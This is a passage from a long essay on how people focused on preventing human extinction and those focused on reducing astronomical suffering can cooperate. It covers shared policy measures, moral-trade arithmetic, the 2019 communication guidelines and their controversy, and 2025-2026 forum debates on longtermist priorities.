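Avoiding war might also leave bad international arrangements in place. Althaus and Baumann (2020) mention in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that the Second World War may have made the world more stable in the long run by leading to the United Nations. That is a weak reason to be less afraid of war, since a war with today's weapons might not leave anyone able to build something better. Of the six measures, preventing war probably has the widest support.

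### Better political institutions

Elections, independent courts and a free press make it harder for a leader to start a reckless war and easier for people to expose and stop abuses. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that totalitarian governments caused 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800, and democracies less than 3%.

The essay also reports a survey of 1,084 people about punishment. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents both agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish the evil forever, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% did. Advanced AI could let a government inflict such punishment, so limits on what any ruling group can do to others protect against s-risks as well as war.

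These limits may not protect beings who can't vote. The essay's death figures leave out animals, and factory farming has grown in democracies too. Digital minds could be just as easy to ignore.

Promoting good institutions abroad can also backfire. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an Indonesian scholar pointed out that the United States presented liberal democracy as a universal model while supporting purges in Indonesia that killed 500,000 to 1 million people in 1965–66. A co-author replied that fanatical anti-communism drove this support, which violated liberal principles. Another reader noted that communists can excuse communist crimes the same way. The co-author's better argument was that American officials had to hide such operations from Congress and the public, and that a free press and open archives later helped expose them. That argument supports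 improving checks on power at home more than it supports spreading a political system abroad.

### Keeping cruel or ruthless people from power

Althaus and Baumann are most worried about leaders who are highly manipulative, narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic. People with these traits tend to take more risks and are probably more willing to make threats. If such a person ran an AI project, they might ignore signs that the system was dangerous, which could lead to extinction. A sadist with permanent control of the world could create suffering on purpose, and nobody could stop it.

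The evidence is suggestive. In one study that Althaus and Baumann cite, American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. But historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Althaus and Baumann also call the evidence for many of the links to long-term risk fairly weak.

One proposal for keeping dangerous people out of high office is to develop personality tests that clever people can't cheat, perhaps based on reports from former colleagues or on brain scans. The greatest danger is that a government could use such tests to brand its opponents as psychopaths. Even a test used honestly would make many mistakes. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 candidates are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. It would flag 90 dangerous people and 495 harmless ones, so about 85% of those flagged would be harmless. Term limits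 and independent courts are safer because they restrain every leader, including those a test would miss.

### Wider moral concern

Many s-risks involve beings whose suffering people might ignore. *Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez, 2021) argues that extending moral concern to all sentient beings would make such neglect less likely. Concern for one group may encourage concern for others. For example, William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the slave trade, also helped found one of the first animal protection societies. The effect on survival is less direct, though people who care more about future generations have more reason to prevent extinction.

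Changing people's beliefs may not be enough, judging by how people treat farmed animals. People could also extend concern too far and spend resources on things that feel nothing. Anthis and Paez consider this less worrying than caring about too few beings, because people have more often made that mistake.

Vinding's *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering* describes a more serious danger, which is that people who care about a kind of being often want more of them to exist. For example, people who care about wild animals usually want to preserve their habitats, even if many of the animals there live badly. People who care about digital minds might want to create as many happy ones as possible and accept that some will suffer. Someone who doesn't care about these beings has less reason to create them.

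Vinding imagines a future with 10³⁰ beings who each live for 100 years. Even someone who cares about all of them would allow more than 10²⁸ years of the worst suffering if they accept one day of it in exchange for ten years of bliss.

Vinding still expects wider moral concern to do more good than harm, but recommends promoting greater concern for suffering alongside it. This addition would make the measure safer for suffering-focused people but less attractive to upside-focused people, who might fear it would turn society against creating happy lives. Both groups could more easily support a campaign against cruelty that took no position on how many animals or digital minds should exist.

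### Slowing AI development

Slower development would give researchers more time to prevent an AI takeover and to guard against near misses and threats between AI systems. It would also give everyone longer to decide how to treat digital minds before those decisions become permanent. Baumann sees taking precautions against dangerous technology, rather than rushing to build it, as a goal both sides share.

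The benefit of delaying AI depends on how people use the extra time. If the risk of a near miss rises before it falls, as Tomasik suspects, a delay that ended too early could increase the suffering risk from AI.

A slowdown could also backfire if only careful developers took part, since reckless ones might then take the lead. And it would prolong other dangers that safe AI might remove. Suppose these add up to a 0.05% chance of extinction each year. A ten-year delay would then have to cut the risk of extinction from AI by more than about half a percentage point to make survival more likely. That is a twentieth of the risk from AI if that risk is 10%, and half of it if the risk is 1%.

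A narrower halt might mainly reduce suffering. According to *The Moral Circle, Suffering, and Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that could lead to artificial consciousness. Such a moratorium might prevent a great deal of digital suffering but would do less to prevent extinction, because an AI could take over without being conscious.

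### Rules for space settlement

80,000 Hours' *Space governance* describes small, fast probes that could build settlements in space and then copies of themselves. If people launched many at once, the values and institutions of these first settlements might last for billions of years. *Risks from bad space governance* therefore calls for rules that can be enforced wherever anyone lives and that would stop malevolent people from creating a lot of suffering in physical or digital form.

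Other rules could make survival more likely much sooner. Militaries use satellites to detect missile launches, so a country that suddenly lost them might wrongly conclude that it was under attack. A ban on targeting these satellites would make such a mistake less likely.

Rules that delayed space settlement could reduce humanity's chance of survival. Gottlieb (2022) argues in *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation* that large, self-sufficient settlements are a plausible way to reduce existential risk. But 80,000 Hours thinks such settlements are a long way off, and that settlements would be of little use for recovering from a disaster on Earth until they could support themselves. A short delay now would therefore probably reduce humanity's chance of survival only slightly.

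Rules might also increase suffering. Secure property rights could attract investment and speed up expansion, and an authority strong enough to enforce rules everywhere could become a tyranny. Tomasik is pessimistic about space colonisation, but he recommends making it go well if it happens, rather than opposing other people's hopes for it. Rules about how settlers treat sentient beings fit this advice better than a ban on settlement.

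### Imposing risks on people who can't consent

Knutsson objects to exposing people to great harm without their consent for others' benefit, even if the expected benefits are greater than the harms. This objection applies to preventing extinction as well as to colonising space.

Knutsson gives the example of driving an injured person to hospital fast enough to put pedestrians at slightly greater risk. This seems right if it has a good chance of saving the passenger from chronic pain, but taking the same risk only to make someone's pleasure more intense seems wrong. He calls such pleasure a pure benefit, meaning one that doesn't reduce anything bad.

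Filling space with happy people would be a pure benefit too, and the possible harm would be much worse than a road accident. The people harmed would not be the ones who might have benefited, because a terrible future and a wonderful one would almost certainly contain different individuals. Knutsson concludes that people should generally try to prevent extinction only in ways that reduce the risk of severe, large-scale suffering, or at least don't increase it.

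This argument is strongest against preventing extinction for the sake of happy people who don't exist yet. Preventing a catastrophe also saves people alive now, which makes it more like the drive to hospital. Knutsson agrees that these deaths matter as much as deaths in any other disaster, but he thinks it is somewhat selfish for a generation to protect itself by putting later ones in danger.

People with upside-focused views can object that Knutsson's rule limits increases in s-risk but sets no matching limit on making a wonderful future less likely. The rule would count against a policy that made such a future ten percentage points more likely if it also added a one-in-a-billion chance of an s-risk. Yet it would allow a policy that made that future ten points less likely, however much happiness this prevented, as long as the policy removed a one-in-a-billion chance of an s-risk and harmed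 nobody alive.

Knutsson could reply that nobody suffers from never being born. He also doubts that anything has positive value, so he sees no loss that would need a matching limit. But upside-focused people dispute this, so they are unlikely to accept the rule. They might accept a two-way version, in which neither side may substantially increase the risk the other most wants to reduce. Most of the six measures could satisfy both versions if people designed them carefully.

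### Convenient agreement

A measure that is good for both aims is rarely the best for either. Suppose there are 100 measures, and their benefits for survival and for reducing suffering follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5. On average, the best measure for survival would reduce suffering more than the typical measure does, but only by half as much as the best measure for reducing suffering would.

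People should be suspicious if their favourite project for one aim also turns out to be the best for another. Someone who has spent years on animal welfare may want to believe that it is also the best way to improve the far future, and a specialist in preventing war may want to believe the same about peace. An essay in Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) applies this warning to antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, and calls its fit with reducing suffering "a case of suspicious convergence".

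A measure that reduces both risks can be better than dividing money between two specialised ones. Suppose a donor could buy ten units of progress on survival or ten on reducing suffering, with no effect on the other aim. Splitting the money would buy five of each, so a shared measure would be better for both aims if it delivered more than five of each for the same money.

Even measures that help both aims compete for time and money. *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion* tentatively favors widening moral concern over preventing extinction from AI. Ajantaival suggests not concentrating on a single measure, because the worst s-risks probably arise when several dangerous conditions occur together, such as a war, a cruel leader and powerful technology. It may therefore be better to keep the risk from each condition fairly low than to eliminate one.

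## How have the two sides cooperated, and what still divides them?

People who disagree about which risk matters more can each advance their own values by working together, without changing their minds. In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way for opponents to do this. Charities that campaign for and against gun control largely cancel each other out, so each could withdraw the same amount and give it to a cause both support, such as aid to poor countries. Gun policy would stay the same and the aid would do extra good. Ord called such exchanges "moral trade" in a 2015 paper of that title.

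In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik applies the idea to an imagined race between deep ecologists and animal welfarists to control the first artificial general intelligence. The ecologists want to keep wild nature as it is, including its suffering, while the welfarists would remove most of it. Each side has a 50% chance of winning. If winning is worth 100 to either side and losing is worth nothing, each side's expected value is 50. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. If each side values this deal at 60, each gets 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

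### An example with three projects

Suppose a group of upside-focused donors and a group of downside-focused donors each have 10 units of money. The table shows invented scores for each unit spent. Each group scores by its own values, so scores can't be meaningfully added across the groups.

| Project | Upside-focused score per unit | Downside-focused score per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Survival only | +10 | −2 |
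| S-risk only | +1 | +8 |
| Joint project | +8 | +6 |

If each group funds its favourite project, the upside-focused donors get 100 from their own survival work and 10 from the other group's s-risk work, which makes 110. The downside-focused donors get 80 from their s-risk work and lose 20 because of the other group's survival work, which leaves 60. If both groups put everything into the joint project, the upside-focused donors get 160 and the downside-focused donors get 120.

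Donors don't always gain by pooling money for a project that helps both aims. If the joint project produced only +4 and +3 per unit, the totals would be 80 and 60. The upside-focused donors would lose 30 and the downside-focused donors would gain nothing, so the deal would fail. Both groups would gain only if the project produced more than 5.5 per unit on the upside-focused scale and more than 3 on the downside-focused scale.

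Even a good deal requires trust, because either group could break its promise. The next table uses the original scores to show what happens if one does.

| Who funds the joint project | Upside-focused total | Downside-focused total |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 160 | 120 |
| Only the downside-focused donors | 180 | 40 |
| Only the upside-focused donors | 90 | 140 |
| Neither group | 110 | 60 |

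Each group gets 20 more by funding its own favourite, whatever the other group does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and donors rarely have a legally enforceable contract. In response, Tomasik argues that groups in the same field meet repeatedly. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the successful strategies cooperated first and punished betrayal. Tomasik therefore thinks people who want to reduce suffering should offer help first, then withdraw it for a while if others don't return it.

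Unequal numbers make the bargain harder. Suppose the upside-focused donors have 18 units and the downside-focused donors have only 2. Working apart, they get 182 and −20. Pooling everything would give them 160 and 120, so the larger group would refuse. But a smaller deal could work. If the downside-focused donors moved both of their units into the joint project and the upside-focused donors moved 4 of their 18, the totals would be 188 and 8. Each unit the smaller group moves adds 7 to the larger group's total, and each unit the larger group moves subtracts 2 from it, so the larger group could move up to 3.5 units for each one the smaller group moves.

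Tomasik accepts that the terms of any such bargain depend on power, even if it would be fairer to give everyone an equal say. He adds that a small movement that expects to grow may not want to settle early for little. But waiting is also risky. Groupon, for example, turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

Other obstacles are psychological. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that cancels out opposed donations in the way Ord suggested. Each side may think its own money achieves more, and donors may give partly to show which side they are on. Offering people money to compromise on something they hold sacred can make them less willing to do so, though they may accept a concession on another sacred value instead.

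A few people might also have good reason to prefer a fight. For someone who thinks value grows with the square of the resources they control, half the universe is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so an even chance of winning everything is twice as good as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such views are rare.

### The communication guidelines of 2019

Suffering-focused groups mostly don't fund campaigns against human survival, so there is little opposing spending that the two sides could agree to cancel. But these groups can offer restraint in how they write about the future, as they did in 2019.

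The groups had seldom worked together before 2018, according to *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020*. The foundation ran the research institute that became the Center on Long-Term Risk. After asking others in the effective altruism movement for feedback, the foundation had moved from promoting its moral views in public towards researching s-risks, which it considered more pressing anyway.

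Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, gave advice to people who focus on suffering. They were worried about readers who might come to hold three beliefs at once:

- The future will probably contain more bad than good.
- People should maximise expected value as they see it, even against common sense and almost everyone else's wishes.
- People should act on unconventional ideas and take them literally.

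Someone who held all three might try to cause extinction, or to obstruct efforts to prevent it. EAF already argued against overriding everyone else, and it didn't want to discourage people from taking ideas seriously, which is central to effective altruism. It therefore proposed doing less to promote pessimism about the future.

Vollmer and colleagues recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks instead of how bad the future could be overall. They said writers who did discuss the deeper questions should include some of the best arguments against their own view. Writers should also promote compromise, put vivid descriptions of suffering in context, and choose honesty if it conflicted with cooperation. In return, EAF hoped for joint retreats with leading AI alignment researchers and better access to donors and talent.

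*Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019) is the counterpart for people who focus on existential risk. Nick Beckstead worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He asked writers to acknowledge that the future might contain great suffering if humanity survives, to state any assumption that future lives will be good on average, and to avoid suggesting that concern for the long-term future is only about extinction. He also suggested that, with receptive audiences, they discuss ways to prevent astronomical harm, and he put this point in bold because it mattered especially to EAF.

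Five organisations, including 80,000 Hours and MIRI, endorsed Beckstead's guidelines, as did Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and the researcher Carl Shulman. Both documents also said that anyone who advocated serious violence for the greater good was unwelcome in the movement.

The two sides cooperated in other ways that year. In May, EAF held a workshop near San Francisco on preventing the worst outcomes from AI, with 21 researchers from organisations including DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI. In July, Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million over two years, slightly more than EAF's budget for 2020.

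#### Was the exchange fair?

Some readers thought the suffering-focused side had given up more. One commenter on EAF's plans argued that people who value happiness and suffering equally already have reason to worry about s-risks, so they concede little by mentioning them, but suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own moral views. EAF replied that the two documents contained similar requests, that balanced writing would persuade more people, and that most of the feedback had been positive.

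Whether the exchange was lopsided depends on what a suffering-focused person wants most. Vollmer and colleagues thought much of their advice was worth following even if nobody reciprocated, because it protected the group's reputation and helped it recruit. Someone who mainly wanted research on s-risks therefore gave up little, but someone who thought spreading suffering-focused ethics was the best way to prevent suffering gave up much more.

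Knutsson (2019), who had worked at EAF's research institute, made more serious objections in an essay on his website. The guidelines were not public at first, yet EAF encouraged academics outside the organisation to follow them. The guidelines discouraged writers from promoting the idea that the future will probably be bad and suggested citing work by Beckstead and his colleagues, who defend the opposite view. Beckstead was also one of the two people who investigated the grant to EAF.

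Knutsson wrote that he was essentially told he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. After a journal accepted his paper on the world destruction argument, an EAF director asked whether he had considered changing its title or abstract. He refused and later left the institute. He added that he didn't think anyone at EAF had bad intentions, and that he didn't have conclusive evidence for everything he raised.

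Knutsson also asked both organisations whether the grant had depended on the guidelines. Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to its public grant page. In a separate post, Knutsson (2019) reports that EAF first said it couldn't share more and then that it didn't want to discuss the matter with him.

EAF's plans support part of this criticism. The foundation wrote that it expected the guidelines to make major funders more interested in s-risks, and gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. This links the guidelines to the grant but doesn't show that the grant was conditional on them. Even if it wasn't, a request to soften an argument is harder to refuse when it comes from a grantmaker.

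EAF later said it should have asked for feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner. It planned to review them after a year and drop them if they worked badly, broadly in line with Tomasik's advice on repeated dealings. The Center on Long-Term Risk then postponed the review by a few months, according to its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*.

### From restraint to common goals

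The guidelines mainly asked people to avoid harming each other's causes. In his 2020 essay on common ground, Baumann worried that movements tend to discuss only their disagreements and then split into factions. He argued that almost everyone who cares about the long-term future wants better values, compromise instead of conflict, careful thought before risky technologies arrive, and a political system that works well.

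People inside the movement can easily overlook the values the two sides share. Both sides think that people should be impartial and that all sentient beings matter, including future ones. Few people outside the movement hold all of these views, so both sides gain if more people adopt them, though Baumann leaves open how easy that would be.

Baumann looks for common ground only in futures where civilisation survives. But he doesn't regard efforts to prevent extinction as uncooperative, since many value systems favour survival. He also points out that someone can value preserving humanity and still make preventing suffering their top priority. The two sides may therefore be able to cooperate even where their practical priorities differ.

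In 2025 Ajantaival returned to the comparison between possible futures and lottery tickets. In this comparison, reducing s-risks raises the average value of the tickets humanity already holds. People can welcome this whether or not they want more tickets, as long as nobody tries to reduce s-risks by causing extinction.

Ajantaival is also concerned with motivation. Reducing s-risks is an abstract task that never ends, and success may be invisible. He therefore suggests working towards positive goals that tend to make s-risks less likely, such as cooperative norms for new technologies or institutions that are better at finding the truth. People can measure progress towards these goals, and they can help without having heard of s-risks. Work that seemed mainly to take resources from other problems would face much more resistance.

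But a popular substitute goal can fail to serve the original aim well. A programme that made governments generally more cooperative might do little to stop an AI system from threatening to create suffering. In the example with three projects, it might give downside-focused donors +3 per unit instead of +6. Ajantaival acknowledges that no substitute goal will match the real one exactly, and says people should keep looking for better ones.

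### The Existential Choices debate

In March 2025, users of the effective altruism movement's online forum spent a week debating whether extra effort does more good by preventing extinction or by improving the futures in which we survive. They placed themselves on a scale from strongly agreeing to strongly disagreeing with the extinction side, and many explained their votes in the *Discussion Thread*.

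Moral views explained some of the votes. A negative utilitarian called CanaanZhou thought the quality of lives mattered more than prolonging humanity's existence. But much of the disagreement was about what people can change. A voter called Buck thought making good futures better was probably more important than preventing extinction, but much less tractable. Another, JoA, suspected that preventing extinction does more harm than good, but was also very unsure that anyone can improve the far future.

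Toby Tremlett, who ran the debate, leaned towards preventing extinction partly because he was uneasy about shaping the future in any other way. He thought that a century ago he would have accepted visions of the future that he would probably dislike now. Kenneth Diao replied that this worry also undermines the case for survival, because it suggests that any future that people choose may turn out badly.

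The votes are hard to interpret because voters used different definitions of extinction. The organisers defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, so an AI that killed everyone but survived would not count as extinction. William Kiely ignored this definition and agreed fairly strongly with the extinction side. Owen Cotton-Barratt used it and disagreed. He thought AI takeover deserved more attention than anything else, but he saw it mainly as a threat to the quality of the future. Two people who wanted to fund the same work could therefore have voted on opposite sides.

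In the symposium that Tremlett organised for the debate, Mogensen raised the more basic problem that extinction is permanent, while changes to values and institutions may fade unless some event locks them in. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. He expects that AI could enforce institutions indefinitely or keep rulers alive, and that whoever settles a star system may be able to defend it against any attacker. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

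Tyler John gave a cynical description of attempts to change humanity's long-term course as power grabs by people with particular values. This helps explain why the two sides can distrust each other's plans for a better future, even when both oppose extinction.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell put the debate's question in mathematical terms by modelling the value of the future as roughly the chance of Surviving multiplied by the expected Flourishing if we survive. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that surviving futures will on average be 10% as good as the best feasible ones. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best feasible value. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would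 raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points.

The comparison is very sensitive to the estimates, as the table shows.

| Chance of Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points |

These figures measure the size of each problem, not how much anyone can do about it. With survival at 80% and flourishing at 10%, raising flourishing to 12.5% would do as much good as guaranteeing survival, but nobody knows how hard that would be. MacAskill considers tractability the strongest objection to his view. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) points out that one company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, while fair rules for digital minds or space would need governments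 to agree.

MacAskill and Trammell also guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, partly because most people want to stay alive and will pay for it. The US government values a life at about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 0.1-percentage-point risk of death is worth $10,000 to each person, or over $1 trillion to the country. In the symposium, Christopher Clay and Tremlett doubted that the $10 million figure shows much about how people value preventing extinction, because departments designed it for much smaller decisions.

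#### Futures worse than nothing

Extinction has a value of zero in the model. A future counts as a failure to survive only if its value differs from zero by no more than 0.1% of the best feasible future's value. A vast dystopia therefore counts as survival and lowers Flourishing. MacAskill and Trammell assume that Flourishing is positive even with such futures included.

The 10% average for Flourishing could include a large risk of very bad futures. Suppose it combines an 80% chance of futures worth 25% of the best with a 20% chance of dystopias worth −50%. Making those dystopias neutral would raise Flourishing to 20%. With survival still at 80%, this would add 8 points to the future's expected value, four times as much as guaranteeing survival would. If someone counted the dystopias three times as heavily, Flourishing would be −10%, and guaranteeing survival would lower the expected value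 by 2 points.

A large gain in flourishing isn't necessarily a large gain for someone who puts suffering first. In this example, Flourishing could rise by 90 percentage points, from 10% to 100%, but only 10 of those points would come from making the dystopias neutral. The other 80 would come from adding good things. People who agree that flourishing matters more than survival can therefore still want very different projects.

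MacAskill says his essays are not opposed to work on s-risks, which might be the top priority on some moral views. Allowing for moral uncertainty, he estimates that bad things such as suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things. That is far below the ratio of 100 or more at which Gloor would call a view clearly downside-focused. MacAskill also expects missed opportunities for good to be more common than the creation of bad things. He adds that many people who work on s-risks have concluded they are clueless about how to reduce them. He suspects that making good futures better is generally more valuable, though he is far from certain.

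### The move away from extinction

By May 2026, Hutchinson thought that people concerned with the very long-term future had noticeably shifted their attention from extinction towards other dangers, especially a few people using AI to seize extreme power. This puzzled her, because extinction is permanent, while the effects of most attempts to influence the distant future fade.

Some of her explanations concern AI itself. Models have turned out to understand human goals better than many researchers expected, so a takeover by an AI with completely alien goals seems less likely. Progress at an intermediate speed may also give a few people time to plan a power grab before governments can respond. If AI became superintelligent within days, nobody would have time to plan one, and if it took many decades, governments could adapt. She also thought the US government was more hostile to AI safety laws,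 and less respectful of limits on its own power, than she might have expected at this point.

Other explanations give people less reason to change their minds. Turmoil at OpenAI had made the danger of power-seeking leaders more vivid, and concentrated power worries many people who find extinction far-fetched. Hutchinson gave somewhat more priority to risks other than extinction than she used to, but feared she was partly following the movement's mood.

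In a comment, MacAskill agreed that priorities had changed. He had asked people at the February 2026 Existential Security Summit where a highly capable person should work if they could be productive in any area, and sixteen replied.

| Rank | Area |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI-enabled concentration of human power |
| 2 | Misaligned, power-seeking AI |
| 3 (tied) | AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making |
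| 3 (tied) | Governance after AGI |
| 5 | Biological risks |
| 6 | The character of AI systems |
| 7 | The wellbeing and rights of AI systems |
| 8 | Acausal trade (cooperation between agents that cannot communicate) |
| 9 | Space governance |

MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and that respondents may not have been typical even of the meeting's attendees. The ranking shows only that some influential people now put other problems above biological risks. MacAskill himself goes further and sees a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will prevent Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars.

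The shift doesn't mean that upside-focused people have adopted suffering-focused values. Matthew Rendall suggested in the comments that growing concern about s-risks might explain the shift. Hutchinson doubted this, because people had discussed s-risks for over a decade and she thought the strongest arguments for worrying about them involve misaligned AI, not powerful humans. Suffering-focused people may welcome more work on tyranny and on how to treat digital minds, but the people doing that work may mainly want to make good futures better.

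Tremlett (2026), in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, scheduled a forum debate for late March on whether a world where AI goes well for humans would, by default, also go well for other sentient beings. Users had chosen the topic from a list, though it came third in their vote.

### Remaining disputes

#### Funding

In the 2025 debate, Kenneth Diao argued that very rich and influential people already worry about extinction, which makes suffering risks more neglected. A year later MacAskill estimated that the effective altruism and AI safety communities still devoted perhaps 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled labour to AI safety as to preventing AI-enabled power grabs. Most of the money and labour had therefore not yet moved, despite the recent change in priorities.

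A lack of staff, as well as money, holds back work on s-risks. At the end of 2019, EAF's grant fund held $600,000 it had not managed to give away, partly because it had failed to fill an analyst's job, and more donations would have achieved little without people to spend them well.

A suffering-focused group that depends on an upside-focused funder may avoid conclusions the funder dislikes, even if nobody asks it to. By the end of 2020, a new organisation, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, had agreed to pay part of the Center on Long-Term Risk's costs. A research group with several independent funders would be better able to cope with losing one over an unwelcome conclusion.

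#### Public messages

The forum user jackva objected to a public debate that weighed extinction against other risks. Jackva argued that few projects differ clearly enough for the answer to matter, and that the discussion could make the movement look out of touch and drive away allies. Knutsson had almost the opposite complaint about the 2019 guidelines, which was that people were deciding in private what others should say about the future.

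Both have a point, but secrecy seems the greater danger to trust between the two sides. A public argument may put off some allies, but a private agreement about which ideas to promote can make people doubt everything the participants write. Publishing the guidelines let others judge them.

#### Pure survival work

No guideline can settle whether preventing extinction is good if it leaves the quality of the future unchanged. When a commenter asked whether the guidelines discouraged people from arguing against work on extinction risk, EAF's short answer was that such arguments seemed fine. It was more cautious about advocacy of voluntary extinction, which it thought might inspire riskier writing.

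In the 2025 debate, voter John Salter wrote that reducing extinction risk only multiplies a bad future. Greg Colbourn asked why Salter didn't then try to increase the risk. Salter answered that this would be hard without breaking good rules against lying and killing. Michael St Jules added that people who hold this view can still openly try to persuade others not to work on survival. Such persuasion is honest disagreement, but it could make cooperation harder if it succeeded.

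Compensation might help. In the example with three projects, four units of pure survival work set the downside-focused donors back by 8, and one unit of s-risk work makes up that 8. Upside-focused donors with five units could split them four to one and leave the other group no worse off, though they would get 41 instead of 50 themselves. Agreeing on the numbers is the hard part, since someone who expects a cruel AI to replace humanity may not think survival work does any harm at all.

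#### Expansion into space

Tomasik would let others pursue space colonisation despite his doubts, and hopes they will support safeguards against suffering in return. Baumann suggests that both sides could oppose reckless expansion, which might increase extinction risks as well as s-risks. But an upside-focused person may accept delaying expansion only to make it go better, while many downside-focused people would be relieved if it never happened.

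In the comments on Hutchinson's essay, OscarD argued that the first spread to other galaxies will probably lock in the values of whoever sends the missions, and may become possible soon. Hutchinson replied that faster ships might overtake the early ones, which would give later generations another chance. The two sides' hopes differ most on space governance, yet the sixteen respondents to MacAskill's survey gave it the lowest priority.

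A bargain over space would be much easier to make before anyone leaves Earth, while people can negotiate quickly and check whether others keep their promises. Tomasik considers a parliament for the Virgo Supercluster, which is about 110 million light-years across. The most distant members would need 55 million years to send their representatives to the supercluster's centre as digital copies, and another 55 million to hear the parliament's decisions.
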